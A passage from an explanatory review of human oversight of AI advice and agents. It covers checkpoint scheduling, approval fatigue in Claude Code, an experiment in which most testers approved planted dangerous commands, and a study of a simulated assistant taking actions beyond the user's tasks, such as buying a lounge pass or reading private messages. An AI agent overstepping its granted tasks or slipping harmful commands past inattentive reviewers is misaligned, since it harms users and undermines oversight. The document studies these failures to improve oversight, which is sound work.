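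The best time to show a suggestion also depends on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues separated people who often followed bad advice from those who seldom did. Under time pressure, asking people for their own answer before showing the suggestion improved the first group's accuracy on hard puzzles. For the second group, it mostly just took longer. How often people followed bad advice in the first half of the session predicted how often they did so in the second half, so software could in principle learn whom to ask first.

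People who make a first judgment alone are not always as stubborn as the radiologists were. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Their final estimates gave a weight of 0.57 to their own first figure and 0.41 to the AI's, or 0.50 and 0.48 under time pressure. The pathologists could compromise between two percentages, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no diagnosis. These results don't show whether they would have moved further toward the AI's figure if they had seen it from the start.

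Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Asking for a judgment before showing advice, with "I don't know" as an option, might preserve some of that caution, but the experiment did not vary when the advice appeared.

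Asking people for their own answer first mainly adds delay when they would have caught the machine's mistakes anyway, or when they won't reconsider an answer once they have given it. It also does little for someone who has no basis for a view. At 09:10, the shop's engineer has not yet opened the error log and could only guess at the cause of the failures. Asking for that guess may just give the engineer something to defend. These experiments suggest that asking first would reduce the agent's influence on the analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, but would not necessarily improve their analysis.

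### How often to offer help

Programmers have to read a code suggestion before they can reject it, so an assistant that shows one at every pause can waste more time than it saves. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues took up this problem in *When to show a suggestion?* (2024), which uses feedback from programmers to improve AI assistance. The simplest model is Horvitz's threshold, measured in time. If p is the chance that the programmer uses the suggestion, S the time it then saves and R the time needed to read it, showing it pays when

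p × S > R.

Suppose a suggested function takes 12 seconds to read and saves 60 seconds if the programmer uses it. It is worth showing if the programmer is more than 20% likely to use it. If the suggestion also interrupts a train of thought that takes another 18 seconds to recover, the threshold rises to 50%. The same suggestion can therefore be worth showing when the programmer has stopped to think, but not when they are typing steadily.

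A model that decides when to show a suggestion should predict how much time it will save, not only whether the programmer will accept it. Programmers might accept the last few characters of a line 90% of the time, but if reading them takes one second and typing them takes one second, showing them loses a tenth of a second on average. Showing the function above, which has a 30% chance of acceptance, saves six seconds on average. The model should also subtract the expected time spent repairing wrong code that the programmer accepts.

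Showing suggestions selectively has worked in other tasks. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Noti and Chen in which software predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. It showed its prediction only when the software was more likely than the person to be right, which led to better decisions than showing every prediction. Ma and others found similar results for predictions of people's incomes.

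However, people may rely more on advice that they see less often. In Swaroop's experiment, one group received immediate advice on some puzzles, later advice on others and none on the rest. Without time pressure, this group followed bad immediate advice more often than people who received immediate advice on every puzzle. The mix was random, so the less frequent advice was no more reliable. The extra trust would be reasonable if the software withheld its doubtful suggestions.

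Some programming assistants now offer help without being asked. Zhou and colleagues describe systems that track what the user is doing and step in when the user seems likely to need a reminder or suggestion. *Assistance or disruption?*, a 2025 study by Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, examines such programming tools. The same calculation applies, but both S and R can be much larger than for a line of code. An unrequested warning about a design mistake could save an afternoon of work, while a needless one makes the programmer reconstruct a half-finished idea. There is also less evidence that the user wants help, since they haven't asked for it.

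### When an agent should pause for a check

When an AI agent does the work, the designer has to decide when to involve the user. Asking the user about every step can take as long as doing the task by hand. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. When it was wrong, they usually went through the same four stages.

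| Stage | What happens | Time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | The user compares the current result with what they wanted | Once per check |
| Diagnose | The user returns to the last confirmed step and inspects each later one until they find the first mistake | Once per step inspected |
| Correct | The user tells the agent what to change | Once per mistake |
| Redo | The agent repeats the work from the mistaken step up to the check | Once per step repeated |

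The model assigns each step a probability of being right and assumes that, after one mistake, everything that follows is wrong until the user intervenes. Suppose the user has confirmed step i and will next check after step j. The expected time for the rest of the task is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose steps i + 1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

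The sum covers every step m between i + 1 and j, and V(k) is the lowest expected time to finish the task after the user confirms step k. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from each point. Correction time doesn't affect the schedule, because the user has to correct each mistake no matter when they find it.

Suppose an agent makes four changes to the online shop and gets each right 90% of the time. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and repeating a step takes 30. The table shows the extra time in seconds, excluding the time for the correction itself and assuming the agent makes no mistakes after it.

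| First mistake | Chance | Check only at the end | Check after steps 2 and 4 | Check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Step 1 | 10% | 135 | 85 | 75 |
| Step 2 | 9% | 110 | 60 | 75 |
| Step 3 | 8% | 85 | 85 | 75 |
| Step 4 | 7% | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Average | | 41 | 38 | 52 |

The check after step 2 saves time only when the agent goes wrong in the first two steps, but these savings are large enough to outweigh the time the check takes. The full equation, which also accounts for new mistakes during the repair, gives 47 seconds with a check in the middle, 53 with one only at the end and 60 with a check after every step.

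Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played a cooking game in 16. Each person did each task once with checks at the model's scheduled times and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Most of the saving came from repeating less work. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because people had fewer steps to consider.

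As in the small example, the benefit depended on where the mistake was. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The 13.54% saving comes from runs that all contained a mistake. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in practice would therefore be smaller.

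The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. In simulations, the researchers also tried placing checks at random. The best random schedules had about the same number of checks as the model's and took only slightly longer, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

The number of checks falls as agents improve. For a 16-step image-editing task, the model places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right. The number drops rapidly above 80%, and at 99% only the check at the end remains. The four-step example follows the same pattern, with a check after every step at 70% and a single check at 99%. The best interval between checks also lengthens if checks take more time, or if diagnosing and repeating steps take less.

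The schedule is only as good as the estimate of the agent's accuracy, and the agent may not be as accurate on the user's own work as on a benchmark, or may be more so. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with the benchmark figure and updating it as the agent succeeds or fails. For example, a starting estimate of 90% might count as nine successes in ten attempts. If the agent then gets seven of its next ten steps right, the estimate becomes 16 out of 20, or 80%, and checks become more frequent. The estimate can also vary by step, so that more checks occur where the agent is least reliable.

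The model assumes that a check always reveals a mistake, but participants missed an existing mistake in 5 of the 40 trials in the first study. The model also accounts only for time. A wrong item in a shopping cart takes a few seconds to replace, but repeating the step can't recall an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

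### Which actions are worth checking

Even when time is the only concern, two equally reliable steps may not benefit equally from a check. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, measured the benefit directly. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, software randomly either let it proceed or sent the proposal to a stronger AI model for review. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or, in one of the tests, ask the customer for more information. Comparing outcomes with and without review shows how much a review at that point helped the agent complete its task.

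In a simulated customer service job, reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's information lookups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing its lookups of account details did help. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing GPT-5 nano's use of time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For the tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp, the estimate was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A schedule that treated all these tools alike would make most of its checks where they helped little.

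These estimates are provisional because the agents were small models and, with so many tools compared, some apparent benefits could be chance. A human reviewer would also take longer than an AI and might catch different mistakes. Counting completed tasks also ignores how much harm a mistake does. In the customer service job, reviews clearly helped GPT-5 nano when it proposed cancelling an order, but the result for payment method changes was inconclusive. A shop might still want a person to check those changes, because charging the wrong card does more damage than leaving a request unfinished.

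## How long a person has to decide

The deadline in the release example is 09:40, after which undoing the release no longer brings the stated benefit. An urgency label such as "critical" does not include a deadline.

The deadline, the time an action takes and the time before its effect appears are separate. Suppose the rollback must finish by 09:40 and takes two minutes to run. The engineer then has to approve it by 09:38, and "approve by 09:38" is clearer than "09:40". Failures may take another ten minutes to fall, so a failure rate of 3% at 09:45 would not yet prove that the rollback hadn't worked.

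### Expiry and silence

A suggestion can become wrong before its deadline. Suppose the engineer approves the rollback at 09:12, but the assistant can't start until another job finishes at 09:30. At 09:20, a colleague installs a corrected checkout page, which the rollback would now remove.

The engineer agreed to undo last night's release on the assumption that it was still live and 4% of checkouts were failing. The software should store these assumptions with the approval, test them just before it acts, and ask again if any no longer holds. A time limit on the approval is a cruder safeguard, because a situation can change within a minute or stay the same all day. It is still useful for assumptions the software can't test, such as whether the marketing team is about to start a campaign. Standing permissions, such as telling Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, can also become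 unsafe when circumstances change. A user may grant one while a folder holds only test files, and a month later the same command may delete customer records.

A suggestion should also state what happens if nobody answers. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (2021), Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey had 45 people search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with a countdown of five or ten seconds on the screen. If the time ran out, the bag counted as harmless. One participant in the five-second group let the time run out on every harmless bag instead of answering.

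People with five seconds judged 83.7% of bags correctly, compared with 90.4% for people with ten. The gap was 9.4 percentage points for bags that held a weapon and 4.0 points for harmless ones. Rieger and colleagues conclude that people under pressure ended their search too early. Treating unanswered bags as harmless by default may also have contributed, because this counted as a mistake when the bag held a weapon and as a correct decision when it did not. A real airport would presumably hold any bag that nobody had judged.

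If the engineer at the shop doesn't respond, the release stays in place. At 80% confidence, undoing it automatically would be better on average, but an engineer who is away from the desk has not consented to that. The assistant could call a second engineer at 09:20, while there is still time to decide.

### When a check is worth the delay

At 80% confidence, a conclusive look at the error log would be worth €1,200 if it took no time. But customers keep leaving while the engineer reads. Suppose the avoidable loss is €20,000 at 09:10 and shrinks by €500 a minute. If p is the probability that the release is at fault, undoing it at once gains on average

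p × 20,000 − 6,000.

If the engineer checks for t minutes and then undoes the release only if it is at fault, the average gain is

p × (20,000 − 500 × t − 6,000).

Checking first is therefore better when

(1 − p) × 6,000 > p × 500 × t.

The left side is the average saving from not undoing a sound release. The right side is the average loss from leaving a faulty one running during the check.

| Confidence that the release is at fault | Longest check worth making first | Latest time at which undoing without a check pays |
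|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 minutes | 09:10 |
| 60% | 8 minutes | 09:30 |
| 80% | 3 minutes | 09:35 |
| 90% | 80 seconds | 09:36 |

At 80%, a five-minute look at the log costs €2,000 on average and saves €1,200, so the engineer should not check it, even with half an hour to decide. If no sales were lost before 09:40, the same check would cost nothing. A deadline shows only whether there is time to check, so a suggestion should also state the cost of waiting.

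The last column shows that rolling back the release can stop being worthwhile before 09:40. By 09:38 the avoidable loss has shrunk to €6,000, which is what the rollback costs, so even an engineer who is certain of the cause gains nothing by acting. At 60% confidence, that point comes eight minutes earlier, at 09:30. Because the useful deadline depends on both the size of the effect and the confidence, an assistant that revises either figure should also revise the deadline.

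When confidence is below 30%, the engineer would leave the release alone if they didn't check, so checking doesn't delay anything. A check that takes up to 28 minutes can be worth doing if the engineer has nothing more useful to do.

The time worth spending on a check depends as much on the harm from a mistaken rollback as on the confidence. At 80% confidence, the longest worthwhile check falls from three minutes to one if a mistake costs €2,000 to reverse, and rises to 15 minutes if a mistake would delete €30,000 worth of records. When a mistake is cheap to reverse, the engineer can also roll back the release first and read the log afterwards. A check that would catch only half of the mistaken rollbacks is worth half as much time, or 90 seconds in the original example.

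### Commands in the cockpit, requests in the car

A pilot who receives a collision warning has no time for a lengthy check. According to the FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), which describes an older version of TCAS, the preparatory traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft are closest. The command to climb or descend follows, and the pilot then has five seconds to begin. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes official guidance that a delayed response could "significantly decrease or negate the protection".

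Pilots have little discretion under the rules. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a regulation from the British aviation authority, requires them to follow the command even when it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instruction. IATA, the airlines' association, tells them to disengage the autopilot and follow the command "smoothly and promptly". The alert is correspondingly simple. A voice gives the command, while an instrument marks the rates of climb or descent to avoid in red and those to fly in green.

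An explanation would be of little use here, because the pilot could not read and test it in five seconds. Independent reasoning can also be dangerous. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who chooses a different manoeuvre may fly into the other aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One crew had obeyed its TCAS command to descend, while the other had followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb.

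Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined radar recordings from core European airspace and concluded that pilots often do not fly TCAS advisories correctly. They also found that some aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories.

A request to take over an automated car sets a deadline but doesn't suggest a manoeuvre. The driver has to look up, find the hazard and decide whether to brake or steer, so the request is closer to an alert than a suggestion. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts to bring itself to a stop.

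A car could in principle give a command such as "brake", which would be quicker to obey, but it often requests help because it has reached a situation it can't handle, and so has no reliable command to give. Drivers also lack a pilot's training, and may have been reading when the request came. But a car can fairly safely stop and wait if nobody responds, which an airliner cannot do.

### Advice under time pressure

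Many researchers expect people in a hurry to rely more on software. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats this as well established and uses it to test its proposed measure of reliance on AI. It gives programmers either one hour or four, on the assumption that a valid measure should show more reliance in the one-hour group. Experiments support that expectation less consistently than this design implies.

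In the experiment with alien patients by Swaroop and colleagues, people who saw timers followed bad advice more often when it appeared immediately, with the puzzle. However, they also needed advice more. Timers cut the average score from 0.66 to 0.51 without any AI, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 with immediate advice. The advice therefore added 0.11 points per puzzle without timers and 0.23 with them, so some of the extra reliance was sensible.

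In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their own answer without a time limit. They changed it in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Their first answers were less accurate after the short look, so they had more mistakes to correct.

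People did not clearly accept more of the system's mistakes after the shorter look, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. On those pairs, seeing the wrong verdict cut people's accuracy, relative to their first answers, by 44% after two seconds and 31% after ten. Their final accuracy stayed below 80% at every speed, far worse than the system's.

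Time pressure can also make mistakes larger without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one from the AI in about 7% of their assisted estimates. A judgment counted as correct if it put the share on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues found that these reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

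The luggage screeners are the main exception. Those with five seconds relied on the software no more than those with ten. They had little reason to rely on it, because it was right about 85% of bags and people did slightly better without it (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered before and after seeing advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it, perhaps because people kept the answer they already had.

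More time does not necessarily help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer caught more wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. The participants chose how long to take, so the cases they spent longer on may have been harder.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* tests whether a fuller display makes up for a lack of time. Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an uncrewed vehicle recommended by software. With 12 seconds, people made less accurate decisions and reported a heavier workload. Displays that revealed more of the software's reasoning improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure. An explanation can therefore be worth showing even to someone who has only 12 seconds.

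People under time pressure are also more influenced by how a suggestion is worded. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people in a hurry looked at less of the available information, and their choices depended more on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. An engineer with two minutes to decide may therefore respond differently to "saves €20,000" than to "stops a €20,000 loss", although both describe the same effect.

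### Time-critical advice in US medical regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a lack of time to decide as a reason to regulate software more strictly. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

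Software that fails the criterion is still allowed, but FDA continues to regulate it as a device, and its maker can't avoid that by adding an explanation that users don't have time to read. In one FDA example, a program that recommends care for chronic back pain can fall outside device regulation, but one that recommends care for back pain after an injury can't, because the patient may need immediate treatment. FDA similarly distinguishes predicting a patient's general risk of heart trouble from predicting the risk for the next 24 hours.

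FDA reasons that people over-rely on automated suggestions more in urgent situations, citing a single 2004 paper. Later experiments only partly support this claim, since people in a hurry often relied more on advice but didn't clearly accept more mistakes. The policy doesn't depend on the claim, though, because even a sceptical clinician with thirty seconds to decide can't read the studies behind a recommendation, so someone has to establish beforehand that the software is reliable. Aviation regulators apply the same logic when they certify TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, and then tell pilots to obey it.

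It is unclear how urgent a decision must be before the software supporting it counts as a medical device. At a March 2026 town hall, recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours may still not count as a device, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Alarms for stroke or sepsis remain devices. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has still not defined "time critical". A company whose software gives a doctor 30 minutes to decide can't tell from the guidance whether that software is a device.

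### False urgency

A countdown can hurry people even when there is no penalty for ignoring it. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, every participant had 20 minutes, but only some saw timers. One timer showed the time left in the session. The other showed a "recommended" 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. Nothing happened to people who ignored it, but among participants who received immediate advice, those who saw the timers worked almost twice as fast as those who didn't.

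In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the same researchers switched the timers on and off every five minutes. Once people had worked with timers, they kept up much the same pace without them. An assistant that marks routine requests as urgent could therefore also make people rush the next request, even if it deserves more care.

Some designers create time pressure on purpose. *Cognitive Exoskeleton* (2025) describes software meant to improve people's performance on maths questions by adjusting on-screen time pressure as they answer. The paper calls such pressure "a mixed blessing", because it can sharpen attention but also cause anxiety and mistakes. A countdown set to speed people up may help in arithmetic practice, but it does not indicate when a suggestion expires. Nor does an approval prompt that closes after a minute for technical convenience.

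Few studies test a displayed deadline directly. Swaroop's timers come closest, but neither showed when advice would stop being useful, and they always appeared together. The luggage screeners all saw a countdown. Tatasciore and Loft changed how much time people had, and Hua and colleagues changed how long people could look at the faces. None of these experiments compared people who could see a suggestion's real deadline with people who faced the same deadline without knowing it. It is therefore unclear whether adding "09:40" to the shop's suggestion would improve the engineer's decision.

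The reason for a deadline may be as useful as the time itself. An engineer might have to decide by 09:40 because the shop will change its order format then. If the suggestion gives this reason, the engineer can confirm the change in the schedule and may be able to postpone it, instead of only being able to meet or miss the deadline.

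## When quick approval replaces review

An engineer with half an hour to decide may still approve a suggestion after two seconds. One cause is hurry, and another is that reading suggestions has hardly ever changed the engineer's decision.

Suppose an AI agent asks the shop's engineer for permission 50 times a day, and one request in 1,000 would do damage. Reading a request takes 15 seconds, or about €0.25 of the engineer's time, and the engineer catches half of the harmful requests by reading them. Reading every request is then worthwhile if a harmful one costs the shop more than €500, because 0.001 × 0.5 × €500 = €0.25. Approving without reading is sensible if the agent can only spoil a draft, but not if it can delete the customer database.

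This threshold is higher when checking takes more work. If the engineer has to spend two minutes opening a script to see what a command will do, checking is worthwhile only above €4,000.

The engineer doesn't learn from experience where the threshold lies. A harmful request comes about once a month. The rest of the time, approving without reading saves a few seconds and nothing goes wrong. Even after a bad approval, the damage may not show up until days later, in someone else's work.

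Hospital researchers call the result alert fatigue, and AI developers call it approval fatigue. The quickest response to a hospital alert is usually to dismiss it, so tired doctors reject good suggestions, whereas tired programmers accept bad ones because clicking Yes is the quickest way past an approval prompt.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, where people receive so many messages, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less to a message the more often they have seen it. A hospital should remove useless alerts if the problem is overload, but changing how the alerts look might help if the problem is desensitisation.

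Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

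For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, their acceptance rate was 30% lower (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and the acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in this share. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone doesn't explain the refusals.

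The researchers found no sign of desensitisation, but they could follow only six new reminders long enough to look for it. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated by late in the season. Other studies did find a decline. In one cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. In Cha's study in Seoul, the override rate rose after about a year.

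Nobody judged whether the New York clinicians were right to override the reminders. After overriding a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats. That could be habit, or the same reason could still have applied, since a patient who declined a vaccine in March may well decline it in May.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated check as the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 43% had a rule that allows any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

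Approving 97% of requests would be reasonable if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

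| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

A tester would have added little to the check. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have blocked 89.6% of all dangerous commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

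The testers had little reason to worry about dangerous commands, because they were working in a test environment where a command couldn't destroy anything they valued. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have thought their job was to finish the coding task. A developer with access to a real customer database might block far more than 13.6%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, with a d′ of about 0.8.

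The company has an interest in the result because it sells the agent, built the check and reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. Its evidence from ordinary use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users choose between manual approval and the check themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

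Users treat plans differently from individual commands. When Claude Code proposes a plan and asks for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. A command in the middle of a task may contain nothing they have an opinion about. One plan also covers many commands, so users can review more of the agent's work in the same amount of time.

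The gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention alone, though. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and people may reject a plan just to ask for changes. Anthropic didn't plant a dangerous step in a plan to see who would notice. People can also adopt an agent's approach without much scrutiny, as most of the analysts in Herdağdelen's trial did.

### What users say about their own attention

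Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between these answers. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

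Of Anthropic's testers, 13.6% blocked the planted command, far fewer than we would expect if nearly half of users read carefully and careful readers notice danger. The survey respondents were a different group, volunteers from professional networks and online forums who may care more than average about permissions. People may also overestimate how carefully they read, and someone can read every word of a command without realising what it will do.

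About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a good use of limited time if dangerous requests look dangerous. But the testers approved a command that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, so people who skim for warning signs may miss even obvious ones.

### Adding an explanation

If people approve suggestions without reading them because checking is laborious, a good explanation should help by making checking easier, and it takes little time to read. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, showed 44 people short videos of everyday activities beside a simulated smartwatch. The watch suggested an action, such as opening a playlist, which they could accept or dismiss. An explanation in ordinary sentences added about 4.6 seconds to each decision, and one made of four short items (the wearer's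 goal, activity, location and the object in use) added about 1.9 seconds. For an engineer with 50 prompts a day, even the longer version would add less than four minutes a day.

The short items also raised acceptance by about seven percentage points, while the sentences did not. The study measured only whether people accepted more suggestions, not whether they accepted better ones. The software had low confidence in half of the suggestions, so some of the extra acceptances may have been mistakes.

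In a hospital study, explanations changed where people looked but barely changed how many suggestions they accepted. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, gave 16 nurses and ward managers suggestions for improving a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off. The participants accepted an average of 4.44 out of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and were about equally confident in both cases. Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the share of their gaze on the suggestions rose from 19% to 24%, while the share on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%.

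Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by hand. But the explanations were a poor substitute for the plan, because they were phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing", which restate the aim of a change. A ward manager who wants to know whether the change would leave two inexperienced nurses alone at night still has to look at the plan.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether better displays help people find an agent's mistakes. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, that used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. People using the existing display, a long log of steps and screenshots, missed small but important errors. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items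 in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

The researchers then tried several summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who missed an error often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this reasoning, even though an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a price.

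For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and linked each item to the evidence for it.

| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when people noticed the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

When people with the new display found an error, they found it about 40 seconds sooner than people with the old display, but they judged only two more answers correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. The study had 12 participants, so all of these differences are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saving includes zero, and the one for false confidence only just excludes it.

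The source of the information probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly treated a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Hossain's consequence display, which reduced unsafe approvals, instead used accurate statements from outside the agent.

### Making people think before they accept

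Forced reflection adds a step before people can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

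| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it. People without any AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forced reflection also didn't raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with forced reflection. The extra thought therefore helped people reject wrong suggestions but also led them to reject some right ones.

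People found the systems with forced reflection more complex, and tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. With forced reflection, people who enjoy demanding mental work got the whole answer right on 11% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 2% when they saw suggestions immediately. For the others, the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups became much better at the easier part, finding the right ingredient.

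Asking for an answer first didn't clearly raise accuracy in the later experiments by Swaroop and Fogliato either.

A 30-second wait before each of 50 prompts would take 25 minutes a day, and the engineer would soon start reading email during the waits. Forced reflection therefore suits a few important decisions. Giving people something useful to do with the evidence is less irritating. In *HANSEL* (2026), interactive evidence helped people correctly verify a web agent's answers in less time and with less effort than an ordinary display did. Those tasks had clear right answers, but many of an agent's decisions don't.

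### Rules set in advance

A user could also decide once, when calm, what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, but the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

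One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. People in the last group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automated check first | Own rules |
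|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when the user saw a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
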